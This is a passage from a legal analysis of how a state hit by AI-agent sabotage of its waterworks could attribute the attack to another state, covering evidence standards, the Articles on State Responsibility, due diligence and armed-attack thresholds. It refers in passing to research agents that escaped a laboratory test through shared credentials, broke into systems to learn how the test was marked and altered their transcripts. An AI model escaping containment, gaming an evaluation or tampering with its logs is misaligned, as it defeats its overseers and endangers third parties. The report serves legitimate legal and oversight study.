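No treaty sets how certain a state must be before it blames another for a cyber operation. At the International Court of Justice, a state must prove the facts it alleges, and the Court requires stronger evidence for more serious accusations. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the Court required evidence that was "fully conclusive".

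The ruling closest to the waterworks is *Oil Platforms* (2003). In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and three days later the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms. It attacked more platforms in April 1988 after an American warship struck a mine. Because the United States argued self-defence, the Court held that it had to prove Iran had carried out the attacks. The Court found the evidence on the missile insufficient. Other mines found near the one the warship struck bore serial numbers matching Iranian ones, but the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both sides in the war had been laying mines. It rejected the American justification, though it also dismissed Iran's claim for compensation on a separate ground under a treaty of commerce.

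Familiar malicious code in a pump controller, like a serial number on a mine, shows where the weapon may have come from, but other people may have obtained it. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice never stated how strong the American evidence needed to be, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised it for that in a separate opinion.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that a victim who cannot reach the evidence may rely more freely on inferences from facts, as long as they leave no room for reasonable doubt. It found that Albania must have known of the minefield, without establishing who had laid it. But it also held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what happened there, or shift the burden of proof. A server in the neighbouring country therefore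 justifies questioning its government, but not much more. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court warned that press reports from a single source, however many there are, prove no more than that source does. The same caution applies to press reports of the Taiwan intrusion, which rest largely on one company's findings.

Ministers may have only days to decide who was responsible for an attack, whereas judges have years to weigh evidence. The Tallinn Manual therefore proposes that a state should act as reasonable states would in the same or similar circumstances, judged on what it knew at the time. What is reasonable depends on how reliable, direct and specific the information is, and a graver accusation calls for more confidence. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, took a similar view in 2016 and added that a state does not need absolute certainty.

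In the Hugging Face case, a government could reasonably have concluded on 17 July that a hostile group was responsible, and by 21 July it would have known that this was wrong. Under the standard, that government would not have judged carelessly, but it could still face consequences for acting on its mistake. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken view of the facts does so at its own risk. Lawyers dispute whether an honest mistake can excuse force used in self-defence.

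### Publishing the evidence, joint statements and sanctions

A state does not have to publish its evidence before it responds. Egan took this position for the United States, as did Jeremy Wright for Britain as Attorney General in 2018, and the Tallinn experts agreed. However, a UN group of government experts, including Russians and Chinese, recommended in 2015 that states substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. The recommendation is not binding, but an accused government will quote it. Keeping evidence secret also weakens a state's case in court, because judges cannot rely on what they have not seen.

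Governments have tried to make their accusations more convincing by accusing the same state on the same day, often after sharing intelligence in private. This has been slow. The United States, Britain and others blamed Russia for the destructive NotPetya malware in February 2018, nearly eight months after it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In 2022 the EU, Britain and the United States took eleven weeks to blame Russia for the attack on the Viasat satellite network, which cut remote contact with thousands of German wind turbines. That was quick by earlier standards, but people in a city without water would expect an answer sooner.

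Allies sometimes word their accusations differently. When Western governments condemned the hacking of Microsoft's email servers in July 2021, Britain blamed groups backed by the Chinese state, while the EU said the hacking was conducted from China's territory, a weaker accusation that needs less proof. Governments also seldom say which rule of international law the accused state has broken, so these statements have done little to clarify the law on sabotage.

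Sanctions let a government act on a narrower finding than state responsibility. The EU's sanctions regime for cyberattacks, created in 2019, targets named people and organisations, and its founding decision distinguishes this from holding a state responsible. In July 2020 the EU used it against a unit of Russian military intelligence, partly for the blackouts hackers caused in Ukraine in the winters of 2015 and 2016. It could do this without formally accusing Russia. But the listing came more than four years after the first blackout. It also required named culprits, so there may be nobody to list when an AI agent carries out an attack and its operator hasn't been identified.

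### Identifying agents and keeping logs

Several groups want to make agents traceable before anything goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which each agent would carry a unique, verifiable identifier and expiring credentials that it cannot pass on. Investigators could then establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish copies of the same agent, and a log of every action and message in the chain.

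*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that systems often record an agent's action as if its user had taken it. At OpenAI, many research agents shared one set of credentials for the service that they later used to escape. Separate credentials would at least have made it easier to tell which agent had done what.

In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) propose recording how much a person decided when launching the agent. Their five-level scale runs from an operator who names the target, the method and every step to one who states only an objective and leaves the system to pick the targets and the means. They devised it to help decide when a civilian hacker in a war counts as taking a direct part in the fighting, but an injured state could use the same record to learn whether a person or an agent chose its waterworks as a target.

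They acknowledge several obstacles. Someone who runs an agent on a private computer leaves no log with any company, and these are the operators investigators most need to find. Companies that keep such logs earn nothing from them, and could incur legal liability and draw regulators' attention if a logged operation turns out to be hostile. A careful attacker could also split a vague order into precise-looking pieces, so that a check of the first instruction would misclassify it. Current logging systems also cannot guarantee that nobody has altered the record, a serious weakness given what the agents at OpenAI did to their transcripts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds the cost of fitting such schemes into existing systems, and judged in November 2025 that it was too early to know whether they would work at scale.

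These objections are strongest for deliberate sabotage, since a state that wants to hide will not label its agents. They are weaker for accidents, because a company whose agent escapes from a test would have had no reason to conceal it beforehand. The agent's identifiers and logs would probably be in place, and a suspicious government could learn from them within hours that the incident was a private accident. If most lawful agents carried identifiers, an unlabelled one in a pumping station would also attract attention sooner, though investigators would still have to find out who ran it.

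## Deciding whether a state is responsible for what the agent did

Once investigators establish that a particular army unit, company or gang ran the agent, the advisers must decide whether international law treats that operator's conduct as the act of a state. This is legal attribution, and it starts from the rule that a state is not responsible for the conduct of private people. The Articles on State Responsibility list the relationships that are exceptions to this rule. An adviser can consider them in numerical order, because the earlier ones are generally easier to prove. Intention is irrelevant at this stage. It matters only where the rule that the state broke requires it, as Samuli Haataja explains in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume.

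### Five ways to connect an operator to a state

Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ the conduct of the state. An organ is any person or body to which the state's own law gives that status, such as the army, a court or a city council, whatever its rank. If a military cyber unit launched the agent that burst the mains, Article 4 attributes the launch to the state, and nobody has to show that a minister knew. A body without official status also counts if it depends completely on the state and works merely as its instrument. The International Court of Justice looked for such dependence in the Nicaragua and Bosnian cases and did not find it in either.

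The evidence has to show that the unit ran the agent, not just that the commands passed through its computers. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Tallinn Manual's experts thought tracing an operation to government infrastructure was usually insufficient proof. That caution is more justified now than when the experts wrote the manual, because outsiders can hijack a government's agent.

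Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The usual example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct, though its ticket sales do not. A private firm with a legal mandate to defend government networks also falls under Article 5. If the firm strikes back at a foreign computer without permission, the Tallinn Manual treats the strike as the state's act because it was incidental to the defence. Haataja's chapter applies this to autonomous software. If a firm with authority to attack one country releases a program that spreads to others and does more damage than anyone intended, the state is responsible for all the damage. If the firm adds a ransom demand to enrich itself, the demand is private conduct. Article 5 does not cover a developer that merely sells its model to ministries,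 because the developer has no legal mandate to exercise governmental authority.

Article 7 makes a state responsible for what its officials do even when they disobey orders, as long as they acted in their official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman who kept a boarding house in Mexico City, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible even if they had disobeyed orders, because they had worn uniform and used army premises. Software has no uniform to identify it, so Haataja suggests looking for infrastructure that people associate with a particular state. He imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet to disrupt an Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. The motive is private, but the attack would come through the state's own channels, and the victim could reasonably treat it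 as official.

Article 8 covers private people who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Kubo Mačák argues that these are three separate standards, so meeting any one is enough, although courts have tended to treat direction and control together. Lawyers disagree on how specific an instruction must be. In the Bosnian case the Court required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, not just for a group's activities in general. James Crawford, the Commission's last special rapporteur on the Articles, wrote that when a state gives open-ended instructions, acts that are incidental to the task or conceivably within its terms may count as the state's. This disagreement matters for agents because people usually give an agent a goal and let it work out the steps.

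Article 7 does not cover private people whose conduct Article 8 attributes to the state. When they exceed their authority, the state is responsible for acts that were really incidental to their mission, but not for acts that clearly went beyond it. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a company that a state authorises to attack another country's industrial control systems. The state is responsible if the company's malware spreads and damages systems in a third country, but not if the company uses the malware against a different country for its own purposes.

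Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the seizure and decided to prolong it, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Praise or silence is not enough. Haataja's chapter cites the view that American officials' remarks to journalists about Stuxnet would fall short, since adoption has to be clear and come from the highest levels of government. A government may also adopt only some of a group's operations.

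A state might discover that a private agent is already inside a foreign power grid and secretly take control of the agent. Article 11 fits this case poorly because the state has not publicly acknowledged the agent's conduct, but attribution would not depend on that article. Once the state's intelligence officers start running the agent, its actions are their conduct, and therefore the state's, under Article 4.

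### The agent as a tool or as an actor

None of these articles mentions software. Most lawyers who have considered the question treat an agent as a tool, so only the legal position of the person using it matters. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that when a military unit uses an autonomous capability, the operation is an act of the unit's state, whatever the consequences and whether or not the unit could have anticipated them. He thinks autonomy can make it harder to find out who acted but does not make the law of attribution harder to apply. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) similarly concludes that military AI makes it harder to blame individuals but creates no difficulties peculiar to state responsibility.

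Two papers from October 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, base the same conclusion on Article 4. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that a state is responsible for whatever its own organ does, "irrespective of what executed the individual action". In the second paper, Malik and colleagues add that writers on autonomous weapons too often apply Article 8, because its control test was made for groups outside the state and using it on a state's own army would only make the case harder to prove.

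Nuno Marques, a lecturer in cybersecurity, wrote in March 2026 that a state that deploys AI cyber tools is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. This sounds narrower than Schmitt's position, but the two are compatible if foreseeability affects whether the state broke a rule and not whether the act was the state's. An adviser should keep these questions separate, because otherwise a government could try to disown its agent's act by claiming it did not foresee it.

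The alternative is to treat the agent as something like an actor in its own right. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, arrives at this possibility by asking what human conduct links a state to the harm. She argues that attribution always depends on something people did or failed to do that helped cause the breach. When a soldier uses software as a visual aid, the soldier's conduct is enough, but when an air-defence system fires by itself, the relevant conduct is the commanders' decisions to switch it on and set its limits. The same may be true when an operator formally approves targets recommended by software without a real chance to check them.

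Boutin, the best-known proponent of the actor view, treats it as a fallback for a possible future system that develops beyond human control. The link between such a system and any person might be too weak for attribution, so she suggests treating the system itself as acting on the state's instructions or under its control, within the meaning of Article 8. Article 7 could cover cases where it exceeded its authority. She does not much like this solution, because it implies that software can be an independent subject, and she would rather keep people at the centre of the law. She also concludes that existing military AI leaves no gap in state responsibility.

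Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the premise that makes the fallback necessary, which is that attribution requires a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. She argues that attribution is a legal operation that connects conduct to a state because the people concerned were performing the state's functions. She draws on Roberto Ago, an earlier special rapporteur, who wrote that attribution has nothing to do with natural causality, and the International Law Commission (2001) followed his approach. She also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if a commander's decision to switch on an air-defence system is a sufficient link, the decision to deploy a more independent system should be too. Gaeta's reading fits the text of the Articles better, since Article 2 requires only that the conduct be attributable to the state and breach an obligation.

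Both views give the same answer when a state's agent does what the state ordered, but they diverge when the agent deviates. Suppose a military laboratory had run the test that OpenAI ran in July 2026, and its agents had broken into a foreign water utility to learn how the test was marked. If the agents are tools, the laboratory's use of them is the state's act. If they resemble private people under Article 8, the state's responsibility depends on whether the break-in was incidental to their mission or clearly beyond it. Article 7 would not help the claimant because, as Gaeta points out against Boutin, it covers only organs and bodies with public powers. The accused state would therefore have a respectable defence that it lacks on the tool view.

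Haataja thinks that this defence would always fail. In his chapter he considers a state that makes software a legal person, perhaps to escape responsibility. He finds that the software could still count as a state organ or as an entity under state control, so its legal status would not help the state. That argument is convincing. His other argument, that software cannot act outside its instructions, rests on his idea of control in advance, which this year's incidents have weakened. One can describe the Hugging Face break-in as a means to the assigned task, but a government's lawyers could reject that description.

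The two views also give different results when an agent is hijacked. If an outsider takes over an army's agent and uses it to attack a foreign power station, the tool view treats this much like the theft of a soldier's rifle. The shooting is the thief's act, though the army may have to answer for leaving the rifle unguarded. If the agent were an organ of the state, it would be more like a bribed officer, whose abuse of an official position can still be the state's conduct. The actor view could therefore hold the wrong state responsible in one case and fail to hold the right one responsible in the other, which is a good reason to prefer the tool view until a court rules otherwise.

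Nayak and colleagues accept the tool view as existing law but propose treaty language that would weaken it. Under their text, a state is responsible for harm from an autonomous system acting within the limits of its authorisation, unless the state proves that the system was under adequate human control when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. Article 4 contains no such exception. A state may still plead force majeure, an excuse for events beyond its control, but that plea concerns whether the act was wrongful, not whether it is attributed to the state.

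The exception would rarely help a state that had sabotaged a waterworks. The proposal scores human control from 0 to 1, based on how well the state can understand, predict, stop, react to and audit the system. For wholly civilian targets such as water and power, the required score is 0.98. Even the hypothetical well-governed system that the researchers use for comparison scores only 0.91. However, they describe the weights behind these numbers as illustrative, and a treaty conference might choose more lenient ones.

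### Effective control and overall control

Lawyers have argued longest over the word "control" in Article 8. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered US support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had financed, trained and armed them, and had helped them choose targets and plan operations. The court held that this support did not make the contras' conduct attributable to the United States. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control over the specific operations in which the contras broke the law. The Tallinn Manual applies the same standard to cyber operations, and explains effective control as the ability both to start parts of an operation and to order parts already under way to stop.

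The UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), where its Appeals Chamber had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had been fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The Chamber held that overall control was sufficient. Under this test, the state must help plan and supervise a group's military operations as well as finance and equip it, but need not direct each operation. The Chamber applied the test to organised armed groups. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it still looked for specific instructions from the state or public approval afterwards.

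The International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was trying individuals and needed to know which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the International Court of Justice returned to the question of state responsibility when it considered the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. Belgrade had paid and supplied those forces, but the Court found no proof that it had instructed them to carry out the massacre or had effective control over it. The Court rejected overall control as a basis for responsibility because it stretched the connection between a state and the conduct too far. An adviser who expects to defend a claim before that Court should assume that effective control is the law.

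Some lawyers want to revive the looser "overall control" test for AI. An article in the journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that this test would suit AI weapons better, because people are losing control over how the weapons operate and the algorithms are opaque, which makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state explicitly directed a violation. But when a state's own forces deploy the weapon, Article 4 requires no proof of direction. The argument is stronger for proxies, because a state can now give a contractor a broad objective and let the contractor's AI agent work out how to achieve it.

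Suppose a defence ministry hires a company whose agent then bursts the mains. If the contract names the waterworks as the target, the company has acted on instructions, and the advisers need no control test. Now suppose the ministry pays a retainer, passes on intelligence about foreign utilities and reviews the company's plans each month. The company's staff tell the agent to disrupt the region's utilities, and the agent picks the waterworks. The claim of effective control is probably too weak, because the ministry directed no particular operation. Haataja's chapter cites Hannah Tonkin, an expert on military contractors, on what would strengthen it: a detailed contract, a leading role for the state in selecting and planning the operation, and equipment from the state. Under the overall-control test, the monthly reviews alone might be enough if a court were willing to treat a company like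 an organised armed group.

The ministry might add that nobody controlled the agent once it was running. Haataja argues that earlier control still counts. On this view, if the state effectively controlled the company when the company programmed and released the agent, the state is responsible for the effects, including unforeseeable ones. This argument works well when the agent pursued its makers' goal in an unexpected way, but less well when it took up a different goal.

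Suppose that a criminal gang in the neighbouring country runs the agent to extort money from utilities, and the police know but look away as long as the gang attacks only foreigners. The state does not have effective control, because it neither started nor directed the operation. It does not have overall control either, since tolerating the gang is less involvement than even financing it. Nor are the attacks attributable to the state under Article 11, because declining to condemn or stop a group does not amount to adopting its acts. If the intelligence service began sending the gang lists of targets, it would be giving instructions, and the attacks would then be attributable to the state.

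A government that supplies the gang with the agent is an intermediate case. On the Tallinn Manual's reasoning, providing malware does not amount to effective control of what the recipients do with it. But supplying the agent is the government's own act and can itself be wrongful. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras and found that arming and training them had violated the ban on force. A state that cannot attribute its burst mains to its neighbour may therefore still have a strong claim against that neighbour for supplying the agent.

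### When a private developer's agent escapes

An injured state has a much weaker basis for holding another state responsible when the agent escapes from a private laboratory. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a foreign water utility in July 2026, an adviser would have found no article that attributed the break-in to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and no American law made its test an exercise of governmental authority. Published accounts give no sign that officials ordered the test or adopted the result. The break-in would have been a private act, for which the utility could claim against the company under domestic law. The tool view does not change this, because it attributes the agent's conduct to the company rather than the state.

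The state where the agent operated may still be responsible for its own failure to act. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent its territory from being used to harm other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice also held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania was responsible because it had not warned anyone of the mines. Similarly, in the Tehran embassy case, Iran had already broken its duty to protect the embassy before its leaders adopted the seizure, when the students' conduct was still private.

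Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual applies the duty to a state's territory and to computers abroad that its government controls. The cyber operation must affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for that state. Physical damage is not essential, but a city without water would surely meet the threshold. The state must also have known of the operation or, the experts agreed, should have known of it. Rule 7 then requires the state to take all feasible measures to end the operation. What is feasible depends on the state's means, so a government with a capable cyber agency has to do more than one without. The experts rejected any general duty to monitor networks or prevent attacks in advance.

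Due diligence is therefore too slow to help much against a fast attack. If the agent bursts the mains within minutes, the neighbouring government may learn that its servers were involved only after the damage is done, when there is nothing left to stop. The duty has more effect on an operation that lasts for days, as the intrusion in Taiwan did. Once the injured state sends a precise notice with addresses and times, the neighbour can no longer say that it did not know. If the neighbour then leaves the servers running and the agent strikes again, it has probably breached the duty.

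The rule is harder to apply when the company that made the model is in a third country. If the operator used the model through the company's own service, computers in that country worked out each command, so the sabotage did in a sense use its territory. The Tallinn experts accepted that even a state through which traffic merely passes can owe the duty if it knows of the operation and can effectively stop it, which supports a claim against the third country in this case. It does not support one if the operator downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere, because the third country was then only where the tool was made.

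### Governments that accept due diligence and governments that do not

States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway have published positions that treat it as an obligation, as does the European Union's common position. The Dutch government has said that breaching it can be an internationally wrongful act. The United States has not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation, and Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. These states can point to a 2015 report by a UN group of government experts, which listed the idea among its voluntary norms of responsible behaviour and used the word "should".

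Britain's position is slightly awkward because it won the Corfu Channel case. It argues that no specific customary rule has yet emerged for cyberspace, not that the 1949 judgment was wrong. An injured state can reply that the Court stated a general principle in a case about mines, and that this principle does not need a new custom for every new kind of weapon. This seems the better argument, particularly as states agree that existing international law applies to their use of computers. But it would not oblige a doubting government to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so if an agent escapes from one of their laboratories, the injured state will be relying on a duty that the United States does not recognise.

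### Supervising a laboratory or using its models

Governments increasingly want to test powerful models, inspect the companies that make them and be able to halt dangerous work, but these powers would not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. A regulator controls the conditions under which a company operates, whereas Article 8 requires control over the conduct itself. Even a legal power to shut down an agent meets only half of the Tallinn Manual's description of effective control, because the regulator can stop the agent but cannot direct it to act. State ownership is not enough by itself either. If a government made a laboratory a department of its defence ministry, however, the laboratory would become a state organ, and Article 4 would cover its conduct, including accidents.

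Supervision does affect due diligence, because it can alert a state to danger. OpenAI had a warning from its own monitoring eleven days before its agents escaped. If the law had required the company to report such warnings at once, an official would have known of the danger while there was time to act. A government that watches its laboratories closely is therefore less able to plead ignorance, which gives governments some incentive not to look. The "should have known" standard reduces that incentive but does not remove it, because the experts imposed no general duty to monitor.

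If a ministry uses a commercial model to sabotage a foreign grid, the state is responsible for the sabotage, even though a company owns the model. But the ministry's subscription does not make the state responsible for what the company's other customers do, or for the company's own experiments.

A test that a government commissions is the hardest case. Suppose an intelligence agency pays a laboratory to measure how well its agents can attack pumps on a closed network, and the agents escape and damage real pumps abroad. The laboratory ran the test on the state's instructions, so responsibility under Article 8 depends on whether the damage was incidental to the test or clearly beyond it. The Tallinn Manual's example of malware that spreads to a third country points towards responsibility, but the agency in that example had authorised an attack on somebody, while this one had ordered that nobody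 outside the network be touched. The injured state still has the stronger argument, because the escape happened in the course of the work the agency paid for. After any escape, the injured state's advisers should therefore ask the developer's government whether a public body commissioned the run and when officials first heard that something was wrong.

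## Deciding whether the damage amounts to an armed attack

If the evidence shows that the neighbouring state is responsible for the agent that burst the city's mains, the injured government may take countermeasures, but it may use force only if the damage amounts to an armed attack. No treaty or court has set the number of deaths, broken pumps or days without water that would meet that threshold. Advisers have to rely on a 1986 judgment, an expert restatement, the positions that some governments have published, and past operations that governments mostly avoided classifying.

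### Scale and effects, and the gap below an armed attack

In the Nicaragua case, the United States argued that it had used force partly to defend El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice therefore had to decide whether El Salvador had suffered an armed attack. It held that a state commits an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border if the operation's scale and effects would have made it an armed attack, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. Supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack, although it could be an unlawful use of force. The Court rejected the American claim of self-defence.

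The judges did not explain how to measure scale or effects. The African Union's common position of January 2024, issued on behalf of 55 states, is more specific. Schmitt and Pakkam report that it bases scale on how long the attack lasted, what and where the targets were, and which weapons the attacker used, and effects on the extent of the damage. At the waterworks, the scale is one utility in one city for a week, and the effects are broken pipes, a closed hospital and any illness or death that follows.

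Most governments then compare the result with what conventional weapons would have done. An adviser can ask whether the government would call it an armed attack if foreign soldiers had blown up the same mains. The comparison works well for burst pipes, because explosives would do much the same damage, but badly for an intact pump that will not start, because no conventional weapon has quite that effect.

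The United States does not distinguish between an unlawful use of force and an armed attack. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force", though he added that the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this view of cyber operations, and called the American position an outlier. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a summary of a 2026 paper by two CCDCOE lawyers, reports that Richard Visek, then the acting legal adviser, acknowledged in April 2024 that many states do distinguish the two thresholds.

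There is a reasonable case for the American view that any unlawful use of force permits force in reply. Otherwise, an aggressor can use limited force repeatedly, confident that the victim may not lawfully respond with force. The limits of necessity and proportionality already prevent a skirmish from justifying an invasion. But the Charter uses different words in Articles 2(4) and 51, and under the American view small clashes would more easily become wars. The Court and nearly every published position also support the majority view.

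The disagreement has limited practical effect in cyberspace. In its 2021 statement, the United States expected to find a use of force or armed attack where an operation causes "death, injury, or significant destruction", and most other governments would regard much of that as grave. Governments are more likely to differ over a middling case, such as a few wrecked pumps and no casualties, where the United States might claim a right to use force and France might not. If the injured state asks for American help in such a case, other governments may regard the joint response as a breach of Article 2(4).

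### The eight factors, applied to a waterworks

Every armed attack is also a use of force, so advisers usually decide whether an operation was a use of force before asking whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. Rule 69 of the 2017 Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. The manual suggests eight factors to help with the comparison. They first appeared under Rule 11 of the 2013 edition, Schmitt (2013), *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which offers them as a way to predict how governments will react and stresses that they are not legal criteria.

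If the agent bursts the mains, advisers hardly need the list, because physical damage that is more than trivial is enough by itself. The factors matter more when nothing breaks. Suppose the agent corrupts the software on the pumps' controllers. The pipes are intact, but 300,000 people have no water for a week while engineers restore the system, and the hospital closes.

Severity matters most. Mere inconvenience never amounts to force. For consequences between inconvenience and physical harm, the experts considered their scope, duration and intensity and how far they affect critical national interests. A city without water for a week has suffered far more than inconvenience. If patients died because the hospital had closed, severity alone might be decisive.

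Immediacy is how soon the harm appears. It matters because sudden harm leaves no time for a peaceful settlement. The taps run dry within hours, which supports calling the sabotage a use of force. If an agent instead spoiled the city's filters over several months, the sabotage would score lower on immediacy, even if it eventually made more people ill.

Directness concerns the chain of causes between the act and the harm. Economic sanctions work through markets and may take months to hurt anyone, whereas an explosion injures people directly. Here the chain is short, because the agent's command stops the pumps and that cuts off the water. The accused state might reply that it only launched an agent with a broad goal, and that the agent made thousands of decisions between the launch and the loss of water. That reply is weak if the agent is a tool, because the command to the pumps is then also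 the state's act.

Invasiveness is how far an operation intrudes into the target state's systems. An operation counts as more invasive if it breaks into a well-secured system rather than an open one, or if its intended effects are confined to one country. This factor can, oddly, give a poor town with a default password, like many of the American victims in the summer of 2026, a weaker claim than a rich city with a guarded network. The experts also warned against relying too much on invasiveness, because spying is highly invasive but is not a use of force.

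In this example, the measurability of effects favours the injured state, which can count the households without water, the days the outage lasted and the patients who had to move. Governments are less willing to call an incident a use of force when the harm is hard to quantify, such as a loss of public trust in tap water.

Military character depends on links between the operation and armed forces. A finding of force would be more likely if an army unit ran the agent or if the targeted waterworks supplied a naval base. An operation by a civilian ministry against a civilian utility has little military character.

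The degree of state involvement matters here, whereas legal attribution is a yes-or-no question. Other governments will be readier to call the sabotage a use of force the more closely the neighbour's own services ran the agent. They will be more hesitant if the neighbour only gave a contractor a broad objective, even if the contractor's conduct is legally attributable to the state.

Presumptive legality depends on whether the act is of a type that international law generally allows, such as propaganda, espionage or economic pressure. If the neighbour had stopped selling water to the city, and no treaty obliged it to continue, the city would still have lost its water, but the act would be presumptively lawful. Breaking into the control system and disabling the pumps is not an act of any such type.

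Most of the factors therefore point towards a use of force even though nothing broke. But the list has no weights and no passing score, and the experts expected governments to also consider other matters, such as the political climate, the attacker's record and whether the target is critical infrastructure. The Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* records that Denmark has endorsed the eight factors as useful reference points, and that a 2022 manual for the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard lists all of them. Other states have picked some and added their own, so Schmitt and Pakkam conclude that there is no agreed formula. The list is a good guide to what allies will ask, but it is less useful against a hostile government, which can give each factor whatever weight it likes.

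### From a use of force to an armed attack

Rule 71 of the Tallinn Manual, on self-defence, applies the scale and effects test with a higher threshold. The experts agreed that espionage, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services are not armed attacks. They were less clear about how much physical harm is enough. One passage of the 2013 edition treated any use of force that injures people or damages property as an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a compilation of national positions, cites the 2017 edition for a narrower set of undoubted cases, in which a number of people are seriously injured or killed, or property is significantly damaged. The International Court of Justice has not required a large target, and has indicated that an attack on a single military installation might qualify.

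The experts agreed that all reasonably foreseeable consequences count. Their example was an operation against a water purification plant that leaves people sick or dead from contaminated water. Deaths after the hospital closed would also count if the attacker could have foreseen them. Most also thought that a third country could suffer an armed attack if the effects of an operation aimed elsewhere spread to it. That is a real possibility with an agent that moves between connected networks. Lawyers disagree on whether the attacker must have intended the harm.

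On this basis, burst mains and a week without water are clearly a use of force. Whether they are an armed attack probably depends on how badly people were harmed. If residents died or fell seriously ill, the injured state has a strong claim. If everybody got bottled water and the damage was limited to a few kilometres of pipe, some governments would accept the claim and many would hesitate. Wrecked turbines at a power station are also a borderline case. Denmark has said that interference with a power station's operating system may be an armed attack if it causes serious physical damage, but a government that emphasises the Court's word "gravest" could call it only a use of force.

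Governments also disagree on whether private people can commit an armed attack. Brazil says only a state, or people acting for one, can. France takes broadly the same view, though it once made an exception for the Islamic State group. Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and the United States accept that private groups can. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed, and would have included even a technology company if its operation was devastating enough. On that view, if an agent escaped from a developer's laboratory and caused mass casualties abroad, the victim state could have a right to self-defence even if no state was responsible. But some of the experts would have excluded attacks with purely private motives.

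### Loss of function and economic harm

The main dispute is whether an operation can be an armed attack if it disables systems without breaking anything, or does only economic damage. Some governments focus on the kind of harm and look for death, injury or destruction, because they see self-defence as a response to violence. Others focus on the amount of harm and are willing to count a national power failure or the collapse of the banks.

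There are good arguments for counting loss of function as well as physical damage. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that hostile cyber operations are more likely to cause loss of function than physical damage. If only physical damage counted, a state that bombed a substation would commit an armed attack, but one that kept it switched off for a month would not, although both would leave the same people without heat. The argument against is that physical damage is a fairly objective line. Equipment also fails by accident, outages are usually reversible, and a government looking for a pretext to use force could exaggerate their seriousness. Finland has argued that any interpretation should respect the Charter's purpose of preventing escalation.

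The law scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, propose a middle course. An operation without immediate physical harm could be an armed attack if it stops the state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, cannot easily be reversed, and is attributable to a state or an organised armed group. The dry-tap example would probably fail this test because it affected one city's water, not the essential functions of the whole state, and engineers restored the supply within a week.

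The Charter's drafting history weighs against treating economic harm as an armed attack. The 1945 San Francisco conference rejected Brazil's proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange would be an armed attack. Some did not regard financial loss as the right kind of damage, while others thought the catastrophic effects were enough. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on self-defence, doubted that purely financial losses would qualify, but thought the case would be clearer if the victim's whole economic infrastructure came close to collapse.

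States' published positions differ just as widely. *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), from the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the most restrictive recent statement. It holds that interrupting essential state functions is not in itself an armed attack if nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed. Four years earlier, Singapore had said nearly the opposite, giving a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure as an example of a possible armed attack. The table shows the positions of a representative group of states.

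| State or group | Systems disabled, nothing broken | Economic harm alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2021) | No specific view; looks for "death, injury, or significant destruction" | No specific view |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No specific view; names physical destruction, injury and death among possible factors | No specific view |
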